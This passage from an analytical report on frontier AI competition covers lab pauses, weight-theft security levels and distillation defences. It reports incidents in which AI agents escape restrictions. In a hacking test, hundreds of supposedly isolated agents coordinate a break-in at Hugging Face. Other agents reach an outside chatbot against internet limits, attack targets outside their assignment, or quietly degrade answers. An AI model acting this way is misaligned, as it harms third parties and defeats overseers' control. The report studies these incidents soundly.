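Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year, without waiting for each other or for a large lead. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. After finding that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

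OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

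Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. In the race model, a leader that pauses alone uses up Δ, but Δ stays the same if everyone pauses. This makes coordination attractive to a leader but less so to a follower that hopes to catch up.

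There is little evidence that rivals gained ground because of the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the August hold, and the model set a new record on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then overtook OpenAI on another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but Anthropic had released it on 22 September, before news of OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic still led in December with Claude Fable 5.2. The shelved release probably hurt OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the gap it explains.

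The followers' record is mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 days closer to the leaders at its release in November than Kimi K3 had been, as one would expect if the pauses had held the leaders back. But Raschka's figures for different open-weight models vary by far more than 31 days, and Ergo was much further behind a month later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese lag may grow from between three and six months to nine months. It attributes this to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation, neither of which is related to the pauses.

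This is a weak test of whether a leader can pause without losing too much ground. A two-week pause uses up about an eighth of a four-month lead, and the August pauses covered only part of each company's work. Several leading companies also slowed down in the same months, which limited how much ground any of them could lose to the others. The effects of postponing a large training run may appear only when the resulting model comes out late. The record suggests that a leader can stop some of its work for a few weeks without losing its position to followers, but it doesn't show what would happen if one leader stopped for six months.

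### If AI does the research

The view that followers catch up more cheaply assumes that leaders and followers make progress in roughly the same way. That could change if developers use their best models to do AI research. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that large investors could then widen their advantage by running more and better automated researchers. Ho judged in April 2026 that the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. He expected them to grow within a few years, and thought they could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats a dramatic acceleration of this kind as one plausible course for the years to 2030, along with a slowdown and progress at the present rate.

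The usual way of measuring the lag could miss the start of such a change. Suppose two developers each gain one unit of capability a month and the leader is four months ahead. The leader then builds a model that makes its research 50% faster. By the time the follower has a model that good, four months later, the leader is 6 units ahead instead of 4. If the follower's research then speeds up by 50% too, the follower will stay 6 units behind, but the lag will still be four months.

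If the follower can afford fewer automated researchers, and its research speeds up by only 20%, the lag also grows, reaching 6.4 months after a year and continuing to rise. The follower could avoid some of this growth by renting the leader's model to do its own research, as long as the leader sells access. To protect its lead, the leader could keep such a model for its own staff, and outsiders measuring the lag from public releases would not see it.

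## Guarding model weights and research secrets against theft

Someone could steal the files of a model that the leader keeps for its own staff, even though the model does not appear in any public ranking. A thief who copies the weights skips the experiments and months of training that a follower would need. On the earlier estimates, matching a $1 billion model after four months would still cost a follower hundreds of millions of dollars. A serious hacking operation by a state might cost $10 million.

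The most likely thieves are states and criminal groups, because a rival company would risk prosecution and could hardly sell a stolen model. But a state can give what it steals to its own developers, which still gives them an advantage over the developer it stole from.

The four views imply different outcomes for this contest. If every developer can keep its share, a small lab should be able to protect its smaller holdings for less money. If a leader can strike before others can defend, the danger comes from whoever first has a model that breaks into networks faster than people can repair them. If defence works only for those who can cover every weak point, only large developers will keep their weights. If followers can catch up cheaply without stealing, theft saves the thief only a few months, and guarding a model for much longer than that wastes money.

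### One copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) supplied the framework that most later work on this problem uses. It focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, including the chips, the data and the research. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

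After a theft of model weights, the owner still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot make the thief delete the stolen copy. It also can no longer refuse particular uses of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that encourage developers to release models carefully. Theft therefore matters for safety even if followers would have caught up within half a year, because a thief can misuse the model during those months, before defenders are ready for it.

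Model weights fill terabytes, which helps the defender because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" for that reason. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the only connection out of the building carries 1 megabyte per second, copying them takes 23 days, even if the thief has the whole connection and nobody notices. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about seven and a half months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting outgoing bandwidth in this way. Some thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little except obstruct the developer's own work.

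As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that defences are working, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

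### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each class has a corresponding *security level* (SL), which is the protection a developer needs against it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes and budgets.

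| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Attacker's budget | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days | up to $1,000 | none specified |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | none specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months | up to $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million | 4 |
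| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion | 8 |

Insiders are an exception to these figures. They have far less money than a crime syndicate, but they already have access.

The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker built earlier. A state that pays $500,000 for a flaw in a popular browser and uses it against ten targets has spent $50,000 on each. RAND therefore warns that the usual method of pricing an attack from start to finish overstates what one more attack costs a state. The most capable states can also run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If a state aimed ten of these at one lab and each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded.

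The last column is consistent with Lohn's finding that protection increases quickly as layers are added. Even an attacker that gets through each layer 80% of the time fails in 83% of attempts against eight independent layers.

But the layers have to cover every way in. RAND stresses that money spent defending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Excellent software security will not protect the weights if a lab has left a second, less protected copy on another machine, or if an employee accepts a bribe. This supports the view that partial defence is poor value, although a lab can reduce the problem by keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them. Some experts told RAND that the number of people with access should fall to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

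The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest security levels. One opinion was that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and another was that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

### What developers promise and what the top level requires

Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public commitment about security, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A commitment does not mean outsiders have verified a developer's security. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that labs do not publicly state which level they meet and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A lab that allows this falls short even of SL2, which requires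 weights to stay on servers.

In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet meet SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would involve. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but it does not present their involvement as an endorsement.

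The draft calls for a network with no outside connection. Within it, the weights are kept in smaller enclosures, each confined to a single building and physically limited in how much data can leave. The buildings need shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and only people with the highest clearance may enter the most sensitive areas alone. Existing AI chips lack some of the required security features, and new chips take years to design. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because large transfers between enclosures would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

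Any price for SL5 is a guess until all the hardware it needs exists. Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 costs a developer $500 million and forces an attacker to spend more than $1 billion. The ratio of attack cost to defence cost is then above 2, which favours defence. The $500 million would be under 0.4% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, but a quarter of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in its last completed round. Meta could easily afford it, while Thinking Machines Lab would have to give up much of its research.

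Protection can be worthwhile even when the ratio is unfavourable. If SL4 costs a lab $50 million and raises the price of a successful theft to just over $10 million, the ratio is about 0.2, but the purchase may still be sensible if the lab's model cost $1 billion. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly argues that weights in particular are worth protecting, though he accepts that attackers have many ways in and need only one success. He disagrees with people who think that sophisticated states will get in regardless, or that stopping them would slow research too much.

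Part of the cost is lost business. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center for running models, which engineers could build today with proven technology. It would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers and updates its model every few weeks could not easily work that way.

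### What a small developer can rent

Much of the cost of preventing theft does not depend on the size of the developer. A security team that is always on call, an elite group of outside testers and a shielded building cost about the same for a lab with 130 employees as for one with 5,000, if their models are equally worth stealing. Vetting staff and inspecting laptops cost less for a small lab because it has fewer of both.

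A cloud provider can supply part of the rest. RAND notes that developers get many SL1 protections by using modern platforms, including guarded data centres and standard tools for controlling who signs in. The provider's customers share the cost of these protections. But Murphy and Stone (2025) observe in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that companies renting from a provider such as Google usually also run their own software, which they have to protect themselves. The provider also can't decide which of the lab's employees should be able to copy the weights, or notice that one of them has a grievance. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab that has reached only SL2.

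A developer that rents its chips also relies on a data centre that someone else designed. IAPS says that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a data centre from the start than to add later, and sometimes cannot be added at all. A large developer that builds its own data centre can insist on these features. It can also press chip makers for better protection while a chip is still being designed, which Thiergart and colleagues consider essential for SL5. A lab that rents a few thousand chips probably can't do either.

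IAPS also expects private companies to spend too little, because some of the harm from a theft falls on other people. In the earlier worked example, the defender's chance of success rose from 50% to 75% once it valued the prize as highly as the attacker did. A government could similarly raise a lab's spending by paying part of the bill.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a related case for public money, arguing that states pose threats no single company can meet. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible measures. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, which makes it attractive for labs with little money. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers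 and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A thief may prefer the methods behind a model to the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these *algorithmic insights*, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable fit in a few sentences, so an employee can give one away in a conversation at a party, and a stranger can read one off a laptop screen.

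The report lists 44 ways to steal research secrets, six of which were not on the earlier list for weights. Twenty experts helped assess them. Several methods looked feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on the defender's carelessness, such as leaking a password or letting a former employee keep access. The experts worried most about people, including staff who unintentionally reveal too much.

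The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing secrets so that few people know more than one part. At the lower levels, this mostly means sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, and the lab may restrict staff travel, ban working from home and even house staff on site. A company with thousands of researchers could divide them this way and still have large teams. A lab with 40 researchers split into four groups would have only ten in each, and someone who would have combined two groups' ideas may never hear about one of them. Small labs are therefore likely to lose more from strict secrecy, though they also have fewer people who could leak.

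A large rival gains most from stolen research ideas, while a criminal group with little computing power gains more from stolen weights. Weights work immediately for anyone who can afford to run them. A training method is useful only to a developer with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that developer can use it in every later model. Both weights and ideas lose value over time. Some ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else has them too, so it isn't worth reorganising a lab to protect them.

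### What AI does to the price of an intrusion

RAND's estimates of attackers' budgets date from 2024, and AI has already made some attacks cheaper. GLM-5.3 built attacks from published Firefox fixes for about $1,000 each, which is within the budget RAND gives amateur attackers. However, these attacks are worth much less than one that uses a flaw nobody has fixed.

In July, open-weight models were less than seven months behind closed ones on AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so the attack abilities of closed models soon become available to people whom no developer can cut off. Models may also attack without being asked. In September, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that AISI had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. It completed an unrequested attack on targets outside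 its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI can also help the defender, and one experiment directly compared its use in attack and defence. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents. The teams had identical computers with security flaws. On each team, one agent tried to break into the other team's machine while another repaired its own team's machine. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacker had only the address of the machine it was targeting.

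| Result | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept the service running | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defence appears nearly twice as successful as attack on the easiest test. That advantage disappears when the defender must also keep its service running, and the differences between attack and defence on the two stricter tests are not statistically significant. The strictest test is the relevant one for model weights, because repairing a system after the weights are stolen does not undo the theft.

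Balassone and colleagues overstate the result when they treat it as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. Their figures correspond to 13 successful attacks and 7 complete defences out of 46, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The two measures are also not directly comparable, since repairing one flaw may leave others open, and some defenders kept the attacker out only because it never found a way in. The company behind the study makes the software that ran the agents, and the models of 2026 are far stronger than the one tested. The study's more lasting lesson is that which side appears to win depends on how one defines a successful defence.

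*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) similarly finds no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage online and nine that defenders do, then listed 44 likely ways AI might affect them. For example, attackers can choose when and whom to strike, while defenders can design their own networks and monitor activity on them. Lohn also mentions that estimates of what attacks cost vary by a factor of a million. Estimates that far apart can't produce a reliable cost ratio, so the ratios for SL4 and SL5 above are only illustrations.

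Murphy and Stone think the average balance between attack and defence does not reflect the risk to the companies in most danger. They argue that many firms neglect security because attackers have had too few skilled people to target them. Suppose an attempt to break into one such firm has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. The attempt is worth $2,000 on average, so a criminal who must spend $5,000 on skilled labour leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable. British government figures they cite suggest that many firms are exposed. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

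This argument rests on surveys and economic reasoning. It does not fit a leading AI lab, whose weights were worth attacking long before AI made attacks cheaper, but it may fit the lab's suppliers well. A lab that has protected its own systems could still lose secrets through a contractor's unprotected network. Murphy and Stone also find that companies tend to increase security spending sharply after a successful attack. A shop that loses a day's sales may be able to tolerate that delay, but a lab that waits for its first theft will already have lost its weights.

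### Who gets the strongest defensive models

A defender with an old model will miss flaws that an attacker with a new one finds, so access to the best model can matter as much as money.

A model's developer gets to use it first. Murphy and Stone report, for instance, that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen some restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

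Restricting access to a powerful tool keeps it from attackers, but also from most small developers. A lab outside the group has to ask a competitor for help with its defence or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which on recent evidence takes four to seven months or more. Meanwhile, the leader can use its model on its own systems. This part of the contest best fits the view that a leader can act before others can defend, although the leader can also use its head start to protect everyone. For example, when Google fixes a flaw in SQLite, every lab that uses SQLite is safer once it installs the new version.

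### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

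If all 700 agents worked for three days, they did 2,100 days of work. RAND's SL4 attacker, with 100 people for a year, has about 25,000 working days, and its SL3 attacker, with ten people for three months, has about 600. The comparison is crude, because an agent may do much more or much less in a day than a person. But a criminal group would need a lot of money to employ 700 hackers, whereas this attack probably cost OpenAI little more than the computing time it had already set aside for the test.

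OpenAI faced much greater consequences afterwards. Besides the delays to its training, it came under investigation by Senator Josh Hawley, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had not provoked. The harm to the company is harder to estimate, but it still appealed to buyers. The Next Web reported on 3 September that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

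In models of contests, an attacker weighs the prize against the cost, but here the company paying for the attack did not want the prize. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. A large developer's agents may therefore attack a much smaller developer that has nothing the larger one values, and the threat of prosecution will not deter agents that their owner has failed to control. Stopping such an attack inside the company running the test, which has one set of agents to contain, is probably far cheaper than preparing every possible victim for it.

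## Stopping rivals from copying a model through its answers

Stealing a developer's model weights requires getting into its network, but a rival can distil the model by buying its answers and training its own model on them. The developer can limit how much data leaves the building that holds its weights, but limiting answers as tightly would end its business, because answers are what it sells. A single answer also gives away very little. A programmer fixing a thousand bugs and a rival collecting a thousand worked solutions may ask the same questions, so the developer can tell them apart only by the pattern across many accounts.

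Distillation is also a normal technique, which developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, a covert campaign to reproduce another company's model on an industrial scale without permission. Fortune (2026), reporting on Anthropic's first accusation, asked where standard industry practice begins. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that distillation is not illegal. A seller's terms of service can still forbid it, and opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud whatever the purpose.

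### The accusations

Anthropic made the first accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax held 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

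In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, a much larger company, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a letter, Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). It alleged 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

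By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. That is about 1.6 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the June letter. Alibaba may have stepped up its campaign, or Anthropic may have got better at tracing accounts to it.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core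 of these companies' strategy for developing AI.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to copy Fable, by Zhipu (Z.ai), which gave up. These discrepancies are a reason to be careful with the agencies' lists of which company copied which model, though they don't refute the main accusation.

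China has defended distillation more than it has denied it. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique, The Straits Times reports. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that training on American models' output had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. The review is evidence from outside the accusing companies that the practice is common, but it doesn't show that any particular lab used fraud.

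The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports American export controls on advanced chips. It argues that the labs' rapid progress should not count as evidence against the controls, because much of that progress depends on American models. The agencies are part of the government that imposes the controls. SCSP, an American think tank that also wants to protect the American lead, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts.

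### What copying costs

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives Fable's list price as $50 per million tokens of output, double that of Claude Opus, the family that most of the later campaigns targeted. Opus output therefore costs $25 per million tokens. If an average answer is 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 words, it costs 5 cents. For the exchanges in the February disclosure,

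16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens × $25 per million tokens = $800,000

The same assumptions give a price for each campaign that Anthropic counted in its September report.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Price at 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | $7.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | $1.2 million |
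| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | $600,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | $170,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | $20,000 |

At these prices, both a start-up and Alibaba can afford to attack. DeepSeek is far smaller than Alibaba, but its attack ran at about half the daily rate of Alibaba's.

The $800,000 estimate relies on a guess about the length of the answers and leaves out the cost of the questions. Opus input costs $5 per million tokens, so a question of 2,000 tokens adds one cent. If each question came with 50,000 tokens of code, it would add 25 cents, bringing the total for the 16 million exchanges to $4.8 million. But attackers may pay much less than the list price. Uren describes a grey market in China where access to Claude costs as much as 70% to 90% less, which would reduce the $800,000 to between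 $80,000 and $240,000.

The $800,000 is about 1% of RAND's $78 million figure for the cost of training GPT-4, and the best models of 2026 probably cost more to train than GPT-4 did. However, the attacker also needs chips, engineers and a model of its own to train, so it does not get a leading model for $800,000.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek copied. DeepSeek may have paid little for that data. At 5 cents each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February would have cost $7,500. But without a better model to copy, DeepSeek might have had to spend a great deal to produce equally good data, so the omission matters more than that price suggests.

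Because copying is so cheap, the size of a campaign is a poor measure of how much it helped. If a follower plans to spend $100 million on training, an $800,000 campaign is worth running even if the copied answers save just 1% of that budget, or $1 million. The campaigns would be just as large if distillation were only a useful supplement, so their "sheer scale" is weak evidence for the agencies' inference that distillation is central to Chinese AI development.

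### How much copying explains

Rivals also used Claude for purposes other than collecting answers to train on. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as its own model's work, and saved at least some of those answers for training. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude partly to help build its research software, so Alibaba probably trained on fewer answers than the 151 million exchanges attributed to it.

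A small number of good answers can still be useful to a rival. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

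The timing of China's progress doesn't settle the question either. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns back to late 2024, when most of that narrowing had probably already happened. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns were under way. These figures are approximate readings from a chart. Copying may also have begun before the agencies noticed it, and the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP credits Chinese developers with genuine engineering gains and says that benchmarks cannot separate these from the effects of distillation.

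According to the Reuters investigation, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. This fits Ho's earlier estimate that distillation narrows a large gap in computing power without closing it. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

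### The trade in logged conversations

A lab can copy a model using answers to other people's questions. The grey-market resellers relay messages between Claude and their customers, who include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, so they can record both the questions and the answers. Uren reports that some resellers sell these records to Chinese developers, which helps the resellers keep their prices low. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

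Records can be sold more than once, unlike a researcher's time. If five labs each pay a cent for the record of a 5-cent answer, the reseller recovers the full list price. The trade also makes detection harder, because the conversations come from ordinary users with their own problems and don't look like distillation. Even if Anthropic banned every account that a lab controlled, the lab could still buy records of other users' conversations.

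Copying a model through its answers can also expose the private data of the copier's own customers. Anthropic says that the conversations DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and confidential company data. One of Moonshot's users had entered working passwords from several large Chinese companies, apparently without knowing that an American company would receive them.

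### What the defences cost

Developers can look for unusual patterns of use and block the accounts involved, but replacing an account is cheap. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. If each new account cost $10, replacing 5,000 would cost $50,000. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time.

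Blocking legitimate requests by mistake is a larger cost. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's detectors wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and that Anthropic can block a legitimate request and still charge for it. Suppose a developer gets 100 million legitimate requests a day and 3 million from distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers' requests. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it blocks 2.7 million requests from distillers and 100,000 legitimate ones. If the distillers then cut their requests by 99%, it blocks only 27,000 of theirs but still 100,000 legitimate ones. Deterring distillers therefore raises the legitimate share of blocked requests, in this example from about 4% to 79%.

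Identity checks also burden honest customers. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most. It can also ask customers to prove their identity if it sees signs of abuse, and ban those who don't. Uren expects resellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban, because reselling is too profitable to give up. If he is right, identity checks will make copying more expensive without stopping it.

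A developer can make its answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which gives distillers less to copy but also gives honest customers less to check. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains another change, which restricts how customers' software can alter earlier parts of a conversation. Honest customers also make these alterations, for instance to shorten a long conversation, and some now have to rewrite their software or accept a setting that can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic began with new accounts but applied the rule to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If 1,000 customers each spent 20 hours on the change at $100 an hour, it would cost them $2 million, which would not appear in Anthropic's security budget. That is more than twice the list price of the exchanges in the February disclosure.

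The American agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Distillers find it harder to adapt to covert changes than to an open refusal, but an honest customer who comes under suspicion gets worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic faced this problem in June with a related safeguard. In a document published alongside Fable 5, it said the model would quietly give less effective help to some people developing competing AI models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

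After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever it moved their request to an older model. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* describes the safeguard as a defence against distillation, but the document Willison quotes treats distillation separately and says the interventions against it were visible. The objection applies to both, because a researcher testing a model needs to know that the answers come from the model as sold.

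Sharing warnings costs less and helps small developers most, since an attacker one company identifies may be using the same resellers against another. Anthropic says some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It shares technical information about attackers with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and the agencies recommend that the whole industry do the same. Companies may still share too little, as Bono argued about security in general.

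### The reported fall of up to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 15 million, and a 99% cut would reduce them to about 1.5 million. Radar Digital's headline figure of a hundredfold reduction corresponds to the upper end of the range.

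The figure measures how much data distillers collect, not how much worse their models become. If the first million answers teach a model most of what it can learn from Claude, a 90% cut may do little harm to the copy. Anthropic can also count only the distillation it recognises. It will miss attackers it mistakes for customers, so the true fall could be smaller than the measured one. The cut also doesn't remove answers that labs have already collected. Anthropic is the only source for the figure, and it has a commercial reason to want its defences to look effective.

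Even so, a real fall of this size would make copying much more expensive. If an attacker pays for every request and defences make 99% of them useless, it would need 100 times as many requests to get the same data. That would raise the bill for the February exchanges from $800,000 to $80 million, slightly more than GPT-4 cost to train. If defences made 90% of requests useless, the bill would be $8 million.

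An attacker facing such costs can turn to a less protected model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The cost of copying therefore depends on the least protected leading model. A developer that guards its model well may mostly divert attackers to a competitor's model, which still lets them catch up.

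### Refusing to sell

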